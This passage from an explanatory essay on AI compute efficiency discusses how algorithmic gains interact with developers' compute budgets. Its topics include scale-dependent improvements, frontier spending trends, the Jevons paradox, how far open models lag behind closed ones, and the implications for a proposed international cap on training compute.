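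Reasoning models are another partial exception. Their reinforcement learning often uses a symbolic program to check the answers, such as the automatic tests used to train coding agents. Forethought believes this method has probably produced the largest single jump in AI performance of the last few years. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models did as well on some benchmarks as ordinary models with ten times the pretraining compute. But reasoning models also take considerably more compute to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

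### Cheaper old capabilities and a higher frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that greater efficiency has two effects at once. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance because they need less compute, as proponents of small data hope. The performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level with the same resources, so those with the most compute can also build something better than before.

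Suppose a small developer can use 10²³ FLOP and a large one 10²⁶, and a certain capability takes 10²⁴, so only the large developer can reach it. Then someone publishes a method that cuts the compute needed tenfold, and both developers adopt it. The capability now takes 10²³ FLOP, so the small developer can reach it too. But the large developer can now build a model that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP before, so it still has a thousand times as much effective compute as the small one.

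The large developer gains even more if the improvement grows with scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, increasing a transformer's compute a thousandfold lowers its loss as much as increasing an LSTM's compute by a factor of 1,000^(0.093/0.067), or about 15,000. If a new method's advantage grew with scale at the same rate and gave the small developer a tenfold gain, a developer with a thousand times as much compute would gain about 150-fold.

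| Developer | Compute available (FLOP) | Effective compute with a tenfold gain for all | Effective compute with a scale-dependent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Large | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |

So far, the largest developers have used efficiency gains to build more capable models, and have increased their compute as well. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute at the frontier therefore grows about 50-fold a year if Ho's guess of a 10-fold yearly efficiency gain is right, and 15-fold if the gain is only 3-fold. A developer that wanted only to match last year's capability could instead have cut its training compute to a tenth or a third, depending on the gain.

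Spending on compute has also risen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These sums include the cost of running models for customers as well as training and research, so they do not show how much compute a single model needs.

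Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes the rise in spending to the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Cheaper AI could likewise increase use by more than it cuts the cost of each use, which would raise total spending. Spending and efficiency have risen together, but this does not prove that one caused the other. Investors might have paid for larger data centers even if methods had improved more slowly.

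Frontier models sometimes improve without larger training runs. According to a 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into training after pretraining and started from a smaller model. Ho also wrote in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. This is the best evidence that efficiency can sometimes replace scale at the frontier. But the 2025 article's title predicted that GPT-6 would probably not continue the trend, and OpenAI's total spending on compute kept rising.

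People with modest equipment can soon use capabilities that were at first available only from the largest developers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open models, which anyone can download, had trailed the leading closed models by about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. People who use an open model still depend on whoever trained it, and that developer may have needed a lot of compute or a stronger model to learn from.

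Scale dependence would make it harder for small developers to train such models themselves. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would let developers under a fixed limit reach any given level before long. If most past gains came from methods that work best in ever-larger runs, progress under the limit would be slower. Forethought warns that the past may be a poor guide, because research at larger scales could uncover methods that behave quite differently.
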